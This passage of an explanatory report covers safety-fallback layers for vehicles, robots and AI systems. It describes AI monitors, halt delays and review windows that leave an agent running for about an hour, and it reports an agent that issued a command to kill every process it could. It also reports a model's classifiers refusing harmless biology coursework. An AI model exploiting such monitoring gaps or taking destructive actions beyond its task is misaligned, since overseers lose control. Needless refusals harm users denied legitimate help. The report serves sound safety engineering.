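These updates helped more than three million additional steps of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover got into. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the rover had an easier job than a shuttle on a busy street. The table also shows that after 20,000 updates, the rover made fewer unsafe proposals but temporarily ran out of time more often. An engineer who tracked only overrides would have missed the increase in timeouts.

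A second test, also in simulation, used a deliberately undertrained controller for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. The controller initially made unsafe proposals in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates it made them in none. The method needs a simulator that accurately predicts what the rejected action would have done, which is much easier for a rover among fixed obstacles than for a shuttle among pedestrians.

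### Opponents who exploit the override

Other people can learn from the overrides too. A driver who knows that the shuttle always brakes for a short gap can cut in front of it whenever convenient. If the planner has never encountered such a driver, the shuttle may keep getting cut off this way.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate opponents in a game between two four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

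They measure a policy's *exploitability*, which is how far its result against its worst opponent falls below what perfect play would guarantee. They prove that this shortfall can be zero among safe policies. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The argument is similar to the one for a single policy. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any safe improvement would also have been available in the filtered game. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who acts unsafely.

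Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the playing policy behind this filter and keeps the filter on afterward. They compared it with four methods that trained without a filter, and also with versions of those methods that received the S2C filter only after training. Two of the four are shown here:

| Method | Even game: won | Even game: safe | Attack and defense: won | Attack and defense: safe |
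|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Training episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

In the even game, adding the filter later made all four methods safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In attack and defense, it lowered the win rates of three of them by about 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often.

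The strongest opponent in the even game won 11 percentage points more games against S2C than it lost. Against the other methods, the strongest opponent's margin was 54 to 75 points. Some of the opponents had no filter, so S2C also held up against players that could act unsafely. But the margins come from a fixed group of opponents, and an opponent trained specifically to beat S2C might do better. With the learned filter, about a tenth of S2C's games in the even version still included a safety violation.

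On real hardware against a human, S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The next best method succeeded in 5 and 6 rounds, respectively. This gap is too small to show that S2C is better against people.

A crash is bad for both the shuttle and the driver who cuts in, so traffic isn't a zero-sum game. Engineers can still train the planner with simulated drivers and pedestrians who know the braking rule and take advantage of it. The planner could then learn to slow down early when someone is about to cut in, so that the shuttle doesn't have to brake hard. Making the trigger less predictable might also discourage people from exploiting the rule, but it would make the rule harder to check.

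### Choices for the designer

If the override layer will stay on the shuttle, the planner should train with it, at least in the final stage. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, engineers should also include runs without the layer or artificial near-crashes. The planner then learns about the situations the layer normally prevents and can handle some of them itself if the layer fails to activate.

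The training records should contain both the proposed and the executed action, along with a note of whether the layer intervened. How the learning algorithm uses them matters a great deal:

| How training treats an unsafe proposal | Result with the filter off |
|---|---|
| Credits the proposal with the outcome of the correction | Collisions in 98% of episodes (Gadipudi and colleagues) |
| Trains on the replacement action instead | Unsafe proposals in all 1,000 pendulum runs (Phan and colleagues) |
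| Penalizes the proposal | Unsafe proposals in none of 1,000 pendulum runs (Phan and colleagues) |
| Copies the executed action and adds artificial near-collisions | No collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing (Gadipudi and colleagues) |

The tasks differ, so the rows don't rank the methods precisely. The methods in the second and fourth rows both use the safe action but get opposite results. The fourth method imitates safe actions directly and also covers the dangerous states missing from the data, which may explain the difference.

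Whether to penalize overrides depends on the harm they cause. The theorem holds without a penalty, but it assumes that the reward already includes everything that matters. A hard stop can make a standing passenger fall. If the reward counts only travel time, a planner that saves five seconds by rushing up to obstacles and relying on the override to brake will score better than a careful one. The reward should therefore include at least the harm each hard stop causes.

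A larger penalty also discourages reliance on the override, but Markgraf and colleagues point out that it changes the goal of training. The planner may then stay so far from the trigger that it hardly moves in a crowded street. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction is usually better than a fixed one, because the planner can also learn from it which proposals are closer to being safe.

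A new planner also calls for new checks, even if the layer hasn't changed. Suppose the braking rule fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the old planner needs the rule once in 1,000 hours, it fails about once in a million hours. A new planner that leans on the rule might need it once in ten hours, and the rule would then fail once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times as often. After each update, engineers should therefore recheck:

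- how often the layer intervenes, and at what speeds
- how well the planner drives in simulation with the layer off
- whether the layer now intervenes in places where nobody has tested the fallback action
- whether the planner leaves the layer enough computing time
- if the filter is itself a learned model, how accurate it is in the states the new planner visits

Interventions can drop because the planner has become too cautious or the trigger has stopped working, so a drop alone isn't enough to approve an update. Engineers should replay recorded emergencies with the new planner and confirm that the override layer still fires when it should.

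## Fallback rules for language models and software agents

Fallback layers for language models and software agents work on text instead of speed and distance. A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or send an email. Recognizing danger in text usually takes another learned model, so often only the response to that model's flag is hard-coded.

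| Fallback | What triggers it | Which part is fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | A classifier flags the prompt or the answer | The refusal |
| Send the request to a less capable model | A classifier flags the prompt or the answer | The switch, though a learned model writes the new answer |
| Block a tool call | The call matches a forbidden pattern, or a monitor flags it | The block, and often the trigger |
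| Ask a person | The action is on a list of sensitive actions, or a risk score passes a limit | The pause, and sometimes the trigger |
| Halt the job | A monitor flags it, a person orders it, or the control system fails | The halt, and sometimes the trigger |

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. A language model may also refuse a request because its developers trained it to, but that refusal is a trained constraint, not a fallback layer.

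### Refusing or rerouting a request

Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A question about a virus is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from a vetted laboratory than from an anonymous user, so vetting can reduce unnecessary fallbacks without loosening the trigger conditions for everyone.

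Outside testers have documented what happens after a prompt is flagged mainly for the first version, Fable 5, from June 2026. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered flagged prompts instead. Developers using Fable 5 through the API, the interface for building a model into other software, got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activated in under 5% of cases, by Anthropic's count, and that users were told about the switch.

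Rerouting a request to a weaker model resembles switching to the Boeing 777's older control laws, because the service continues at a lower level. Rerouting protects people only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help or reliably refuses to.

The trigger can have several learned stages, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model trained to judge the input and output. Exchanges flagged for cybersecurity then go to Opus 4.8. Scanning source code for weaknesses is allowed, but writing code to attack them triggers the fallback. Biology questions don't trigger it because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field.

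If a request is diverted only when both the probe and a larger second model flag it, the two stages work like two-out-of-two voting. Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second model confirms one in ten of those flags, so that only 0.5% of harmless requests are diverted. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second model confirms 95% of those, the pair misses about 7%. This arrangement saves compute because the larger model processes only what the probe flags.

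The Opus 5 checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads. An agent sorting a security company's documents could therefore trip the checks by opening one, even if the user's instruction was harmless.

### Blocking a tool call

Fixed rules work better for tool calls than for conversation because a call has separate, named fields. A rule can check that a payment is under $500, or that a command deletes nothing outside one folder, without interpreting anyone's intentions.

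Fixed rules can also back up a learned trigger. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide for software developers, a language model rates a user's post as "safe", "review" or "block". Ordinary code then searches the post for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. If it finds any, it sets the verdict to "block" regardless of the model's rating. In the guide's example, the model rates a friendly product comment as safe, but the code blocks it because it contains an email address.

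The rules can only make a verdict stricter. A badly written rule can therefore cause needless blocks, but it can't let through a post that the model would have stopped. The record of each override includes the model's reasoning, so engineers can see where the rule and the model disagree. The guide recommends the same pattern for access control and transaction approval.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its agent had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, but a one-line fixed rule could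 have blocked it. Such a rule covers only commands someone thought to list, whereas the monitor can detect when a series of permitted steps is leading to an outcome the user would not want.

### Asking a person

Many AI assistants block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's monitor adds a trigger that doesn't depend on a list of such actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

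Asking the user works well when one short answer can settle the matter. The household robot that Sobczak and colleagues tested asks a question if its ambiguity score is above 0.40, for example when someone says "Go to the chair" in an apartment with several chairs. A question takes a few seconds and avoids both a trip to the wrong chair and a needless refusal. But users may start approving requests without reading them, just as pilots learned to ignore ground-collision warnings that were usually wrong.

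Engineers also have to decide what happens when the person responding to an alarm can't tell whether it is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a rule for the company's own research. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and send anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

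An agent is therefore paused when there is doubt, but not immediately. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the monitoring system flags a concern, so an agent could keep working for about an hour.

### Halting a job

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

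1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. This prevents a broken safeguard from going unnoticed, but one outage can stop all the company's frontier research jobs at once.

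A learned monitoring model can order the halt, which is itself fixed code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, also describes a more specific trigger. Models train without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Engineers can define this condition far more precisely than "is behaving in a concerning way".

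An agent that issues a command every five seconds would issue seven more during a 35-second delay, and 720 during an hour of human review. Pausing a job automatically for the most serious flags therefore saves much more time than making the halt faster. However, some jobs will be stopped by false flags before anyone has reviewed those flags.

Stopping model output doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent has started. For example, a script the agent launched to delete old files may keep running after the agent loses access to its model. Engineers need a separate way to stop such programs.

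### Refused questions and lost tasks

Most of the measured drawbacks come from Fable 5 soon after its release, when Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were stricter than ideal.

A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions to the model in June 2026. They came from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

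| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards, not the test software. The overall rate of 36% doesn't represent ordinary use, because half the subjects involved biology, chemistry or medicine. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. But the trigger clearly reacted to harmless coursework, much as the shuttle's braking rule reacts to a plastic bag.

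How much a flag lowers a model's score depends heavily on what happens after it. The testing company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other kinds of work, counting refusals as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

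Rerouting did less well on long tasks. Agents' Last Exam tests agents on work with a checkable result, and the safeguards flagged about 35% of its tasks, in some cases partway through:

| Model doing the work | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 throughout | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8 for some or all of the task | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.8 alone, on the whole test | 15.8% |

If Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at its usual rate, the fallback lowered the pass rate by 5.2 points on the 35% of tasks that were diverted, or nearly two fewer passes per 100 tasks overall. This is a rough estimate, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two Fable 5 rates give a weighted average of 21.0% when 35% of tasks are diverted, but the testers reported 22.0% overall.

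In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, since Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the model without safeguards. By that comparison, getting Opus 4.8 for 5% of requests is better than getting it for all of them. The test results support this for users whose requests are rerouted. The argument is weaker for developers who get a refusal, and it doesn't show that 5% is the right rate.

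A refusal can also cost an agent far more than one answer. In the anonymous test, a block appeared as an error, and the test report warns that one such error can halt a larger job that depends on the answer. If each step of a job has an independent chance *q* of a needless block, the chance of at least one block in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A job with 50 steps has a 39% chance of being interrupted at *q* = 1% and a 5% chance at *q* = 0.1%. Real flags cluster by subject, so an agent working on biology may be interrupted almost every time, while one doing bookkeeping rarely is.

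Anthropic has since made the trigger less sensitive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through.

### The cost of monitoring and pausing

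OpenAI estimates that its research monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. Monitoring uses this computing power even if no flag ever halts a job.

Having the model assess its own conversations takes less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds little computation. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

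Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be false. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, the method would flag 78 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review, but using the flags to trigger refusals would block about 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several and reports that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

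Broad halts also stop useful work. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could safely resume. In August 2026, many jobs with its upcoming Astra model were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems first. The company says the stronger security caused great cost and delays, but it doesn't separate the cost of the pauses from that of the engineering work.

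### What carries over from vehicles

Engineers can calculate the shuttle's safe set from its speed and brakes, but they have no comparable equation for which sentences will lead to harm, because that depends on what somebody does with them. They can still prove narrower things about a software agent, such as that it has no permission to change a certain database, but not that every answer it gives is harmless.

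Changing a command just enough to make it safe rarely works either. A car can brake a little harder, but a software agent has no useful midpoint between deleting a customer's account and keeping it. Switching, blocking and selecting work better for language models and software agents.

The most useful idea comes from Black-Box Simplex, which approves an action only when a checked recovery plan is already stored. For software, this could mean letting an agent edit a file only after making a backup. Restoring a backup can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so a person should approve such actions beforehand if they could do serious harm.

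A model that misreads a request may repeat the mistake when it assesses its own answer, but a fixed limit on payments doesn't depend on how the model reads the request.

A refusal can do harm, just as a stopped car can block an ambulance. Someone may urgently need to know whether two medicines are dangerous together, or a company under attack may need help repairing its software. A person who is refused can sometimes ask elsewhere, but when an agent stops partway through a task, the unfinished work may keep causing damage until someone repairs it.

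### An agent halted during a database migration

Suppose an online shop has 100,000 past orders of about $20 each. Its database stores the prices in dollars, and an agent is converting them to cents, so that 20 becomes 2,000. Each command the agent issues converts 5,000 orders and takes five seconds. The shop's software treats the numbers as dollars until the agent switches it to cents at the end.

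After 40 seconds, a monitor flags the agent for opening a file unrelated to its task. The halt takes effect 35 seconds later, by which time the agent has converted 75,000 orders.

If the rule only halts the agent, the shop's software reads the 75,000 orders already converted to cents as costing $2,000 each instead of $20. If the shop automatically refunds one in 1,000 of them before anybody notices, it pays 75 refunds that are each $1,980 too large and loses $148,500. The fallback caused all of that loss if the flag was a false alarm. Staff can't fix the prices by dividing them all by 100, because the other 25,000 are still in dollars.

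A better rule restores a consistent state before it treats the halt as complete:

1. Before the migration starts, fixed code copies the prices and tests that it can restore them. If the test fails, the migration does not begin.
2. When the halt order arrives, the code blocks the agent's output, removes its access to the database and stops any command still running.
3. It pauses refunds and new orders, and saves the half-converted table for investigators.
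4. It restores the old price of each copied order and leaves newer orders alone.
5. It checks the restored prices against the copy and reopens the shop. If they don't match, or if the repair takes more than ten minutes, the shop stays closed and the code calls an engineer.

The agent should not carry out the repair, because its behavior may be the reason for the halt. Step 4 also has to be selective. If the shop receives two orders per second, replacing the whole table with the old copy would erase the 150 orders placed during the migration.

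If the repair takes three minutes, about 360 customers can't place an order on their first attempt. This does some harm, but probably much less than the mistaken refunds. The migration can restart from the beginning once someone has reviewed the flag.

The engineers could avoid most of this repair by having the agent write the prices in cents to a new column and leave the old column unchanged. The shop's software would keep using the old column until a final step switched it to the new one. Halting the agent at any moment before the switch would then not disturb the shop, much as the robot with a verified braking maneuver can stop safely after any movement. The database would need more storage, and the software would have to record each new order in both columns until the switch.

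## Testing the layer and watching it in use

Someone has to approve a fallback layer before it goes into service, whether it brakes a shuttle or halts a software agent. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two questions for that person: whether the engineers built the system correctly (verification) and whether they built the right system (validation). A rule that pulls a car over after every minor collision can pass verification and still be the wrong rule, because the car could drag a trapped pedestrian.

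For the shuttle's braking rule, the work can go in this order:

1. Look for situations in which the rule fails although nothing is broken, and change the design.
2. Test the trigger, the braking and the hand-back separately.
3. Inject faults into the complete shuttle.
4. Calculate how much driving it takes to support each safety claim.
5. Agree on what the operator will record, and on which results will take the shuttles off the road.

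### Finding the situations nobody planned for

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, provides the method for the first step. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked car on a dry, level road | A pipe sticking out of a parked truck, above the distance sensor's beam |
| **Unknown** | Anything nobody thought of that the rule handles anyway | Anything nobody thought of that defeats the rule |

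Engineers try to shrink the unsafe column. They change the design to move known scenarios out of it, and they search for unknown ones so they can deal with those too.

In the standard's terms, the pipe is a "triggering condition", a circumstance that exposes a weakness. (The term is unrelated to the layer's own trigger.) The sensor correctly measures the distance to the truck's tailgate. At 15 m/s the rule brakes 26.25 meters from it, just far enough away to stop at the tailgate. If the pipe sticks out 3 meters, the shuttle hits it at 6 m/s.

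The engineers could mount a second sensor higher up, lower the speed limit near building sites, or make the rule brake 3 meters earlier. In the earlier model of pedestrians crossing the road, needless activations were proportional to the stopping distance, so the extra 3 meters would increase them by about 11%.

Pipes longer than 3 meters would still be dangerous, and the approver needs an estimate of that remaining risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 shuttles drive a combined 400,000 hours a year. A shuttle comes up behind a truck with a protruding load once every 2,000 hours, and one load in 20 is longer than 3 meters. If the planner fails to stop for one in 1,000 of the trucks with these longer loads, the fleet hits a pipe about once a century. If the planner relies on the same low sensor as the rule and never detects the pipe, the fleet hits ten a year. The estimate therefore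 depends almost entirely on whether the planner misses the same pipes as the rule.

Engineers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will occur, even though they can't list them. One method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of events. Suppose test drives produce 400 near misses and activations, and eight of them have a cause that appears only once. Then roughly 2% of future events will have a cause that nobody has seen yet. This estimate applies only to the places and seasons in which the shuttles have driven, so summer testing doesn't reveal much about driving in snow.

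### Testing the trigger, the action and the hand-back

Engineers test **the trigger** on two sets of recordings, one of emergencies and one of ordinary driving. They replay both through the trigger and count the missed activations in the first set and the needless ones in the second. They should not test on the recordings they used to set the threshold. They also need a way to find emergencies that doesn't rely on the shuttle's own detections, such as an extra sensor or a human reviewer, because those detections don't include the obstacles the detector missed.

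Zhong and colleagues use missed collisions as the main safety statistic for their robot's learned risk predictor. The predictor in their full system still missed 14% of collisions, a figure that can't be inferred from the robot's overall success rate.

Replay shows when the trigger fires but not what happens next, because the other vehicles in a recording don't react to the shuttle's braking.

The fallback action has to work from every state it may start in. For the shuttle, that means every combination of speed, slope, load, road surface and steering angle. Sixteen speeds and four values for each of the others give 4,096 combinations. A simulator can run them all, and engineers can then repeat the worst ones on a test track, along with a random sample to check the simulator.

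Testers need to search deliberately for the worst cases, because the random tracks used by Jäger and colleagues missed the sharpest turns. For example, a 5% downhill slope reduces the shuttle's braking by about 0.5 m/s² and lengthens a stop from 15 m/s by 1.7 meters. If the rule doesn't account for the slope, the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

The test should continue after the shuttle stops. Under proposed guidance for the new UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle in its final state should be fully stationary with the parking brake on. A shuttle that stops on a hill and then rolls backward would fail.

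**The hand-back** needs at least three tests:

- Leave the obstacle in place after the stop. The shuttle should not creep toward it.
- Remove the obstacle and measure how long the shuttle takes to drive on.
- Feed the rule a distance that flickers by half a meter around the return threshold for ten minutes, and count how often control changes hands.

The ISO 23793-1 standard on minimal risk maneuvers covers only part of the testing a fallback layer needs. For light-duty vehicles, it specifies a test of the basic maneuver and a test in which a human takes over, along with vehicle, track and weather conditions. The tests don't cover failure detection or the decision to begin the maneuver, so in principle a vehicle could pass them all and have a trigger that never fires on the road. The safety requirements in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are also outside the standard's scope.

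### Injecting faults into the whole system

Parts that work separately can still fail together. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the complete machine fails safely. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break or corrupt something while the whole system is running and watch how it responds:

| Injected fault | What the shuttle should do |
|---|---|
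| Freeze the laser scanner's picture, so that it keeps sending old but plausible data | Notice that the data are stale and slow down |
| Add 2 meters to one of two distance readings | Detect the disagreement and use the shorter distance |
| Make the planner use all the processor time it can get | Brake as promptly as before |
| Disable the steering halfway through a pullover | Switch to a straight stop |
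| Cut the network connection while the shuttle is waiting for remote help | Follow its rule for unanswered requests |

The second test resembles the sensor error behind the 737 MAX crashes, and the third checks one of Sha's conditions for the Simplex proof. For a fleet, engineers should run the last test on every simulated vehicle at once.

Perception errors are especially worth injecting when testing a machine with a learned policy. Engineers can delete a pedestrian from the detector's output for a fraction of a second, then lengthen the gap until the shuttle fails, to find the longest lapse the braking rule can handle. If the gap delays braking by half a second at 15 m/s, the shuttle loses 7.5 meters of stopping distance and, without any spare margin, hits the pedestrian at about 9.5 m/s.

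The number of tests grows quickly when they cover faults that occur together. Thirty faults make 435 pairs, and each pair can begin at many moments. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause, such as failures in two sensors on the same power supply.

### How many miles are enough

Testing on the road gives very strong evidence about common events and very little about rare ones. If severe events happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

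e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that severe events happen less than once in 100 million miles therefore requires driving about 300 million miles without one. If each of the 100 shuttles drives 30,000 miles a year, that takes a century. A single severe event during that driving raises the requirement to about 474 million miles.

A good system can also easily fail this test. If its true rate is one event per 300 million miles, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37% chance of driving 300 million miles without an event.

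Software updates make the problem worse, because miles driven with an old planner are weak evidence about a new one. A planner replaced after a month collects 250,000 miles. Even with no events, that only shows that the rate is below about one event per 83,000 miles.

Aviation sets an even stricter target. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for the most serious failures. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so designers of these systems have to rely mostly on analysis of the design.

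The claim is easier to test in two parts. If the planner needs the braking rule less than once in 100,000 miles, and the rule fails less than once in 1,000 times it is needed, there will be less than one failure in 100 million miles. Showing the first part takes 300,000 miles of driving in which the rule is never needed. Showing the second takes 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure, or 250 hours on a test track at five minutes each. Since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

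That saves a great deal of testing, but it depends on the staged emergencies resembling real ones. In a real emergency, fog can keep both the planner and the fallback rule from detecting an obstacle, and 3,000 runs toward a foam dummy in sunshine don't test that case.

Needless activations are much easier to measure. If they happen once every 500 miles, the fleet has about 16 a day. After a week, with about 115 activations recorded, engineers know the rate to within about 20%. They should therefore be able to judge how annoying the rule is long before they can estimate how many lives it saves.

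### What to record in service

Approval should come with a list of things to record:

| Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| Activations per 1,000 miles, by trigger, speed and place | Clusters at one location, or a trigger that has gone quiet |
| Share judged needless | Reviewers who know the outcome and so underrate the danger |
| Time to recover | The slowest cases as well as the average |
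| Injuries following an activation | Falls inside the shuttle, rear-end crashes and delayed ambulances |
| Changes after a policy update | The same routes and hours before and after |
| Near misses without an activation | Dangers the trigger missed |

The last row is necessary because a log of activations can't contain a missed one.

It is hard to judge whether an activation was needless, because nothing happens after either a successful stop or a pointless one. Engineers can simulate what the planner would have done without the rule, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts other people's behavior. A high share of needless stops also doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, since with the costs assumed earlier, 800 of every 801 stops right at the threshold are needless.

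The layer's proof still holds after the planner is updated, but engineers have to measure the rates again. A rise from 115 activations a week to 155 with the new planner is unlikely to be chance, but a rise to 125 could easily be. Trying the new planner on ten shuttles first limits the damage it can do, but those shuttles would normally have only about 11 activations a week, so a one-week trial would probably reveal a doubling but not a rise of a third.

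Near misses can also give an early warning. A European Commission paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs tested near-miss indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished a random crash from a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83% of the time. These measures are good enough to show that a fleet's driving is getting riskier, but much too crude to identify the few dangerous moments in millions of ordinary ones.

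Someone also has to be responsible for collecting all this. Under the *Safety Monitoring Framework* from TRL, the British transport laboratory, the manufacturer specifies the monitoring its vehicle needs, and the operator then writes its own duties into a safety case for the deployment. The shuttle's manufacturer and operator should also agree beforehand on limits that trigger specific responses. For example, they could return the fleet to the previous planner if activations double, and suspend service on a route after any serious injury that follows an activation there.

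### Why a collision rate needs a fallback rate beside it

A fleet can improve its collision rate by stopping more often and leaving other people to deal with the stopped vehicles. Suppose each fallback stop lasts five minutes in a traffic lane and, as in the earlier invented figures, each minute carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision:

| Per million miles | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
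| Collisions while driving | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fallback stops | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Collisions with the stopped shuttle | 0.1 | 2 |
| All collisions | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Version B is involved in more than twice as many collisions, but a report that counts only those that happen while the shuttle is driving would show it as twice as safe. Even the last row leaves out blocked ambulances and passengers who fall during a stop. Frequent stops also make the planner look better than it is, because after a stop a human often drives the shuttle through the difficult part of the street.

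A single fallback rate can also hide how often each kind of fallback occurs. Zhong and colleagues want a separate rate for each step in their robot's fallback sequence, because a brief stop is far less disruptive than a call to a human operator.

Official reporting doesn't fill this gap. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies in the United States to report certain crashes, so it doesn't cover a stop that only blocks a street. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE International noted in April 2026 that manufacturers don't have to report conflicts that occur while the vehicle is trying to reach it. In July, the group writing the guidance postponed deciding what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision.

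### What the rules require at the end of 2026

The rules for automated driving that the UN adopted in June 2026 come in two parallel sets. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for national law. The main duties are similar. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must:

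- run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor and report on its performance after launch
- install a recorder for safety-relevant data

They must also submit a safety case, which sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them. The vehicle has to drive at least as safely as a competent human.

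Regulation 157 sets figures for its maneuvers, such as a braking limit, but the new rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. According to minutes quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use. This suits learned policies, which can pass a fixed list of tests and fail elsewhere. But it also gives the approver the heavy burden of judging whether the manufacturer's argument is sound. A British paper from September found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them.

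Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on July 30 that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The UN doesn't plan to adopt the guidance on interpreting the regulation until March, so the first approvers may have to work without a final version. Regulators are also considering new requirements for what a vehicle does when remote help doesn't arrive, the problem that caused the San Francisco jam.

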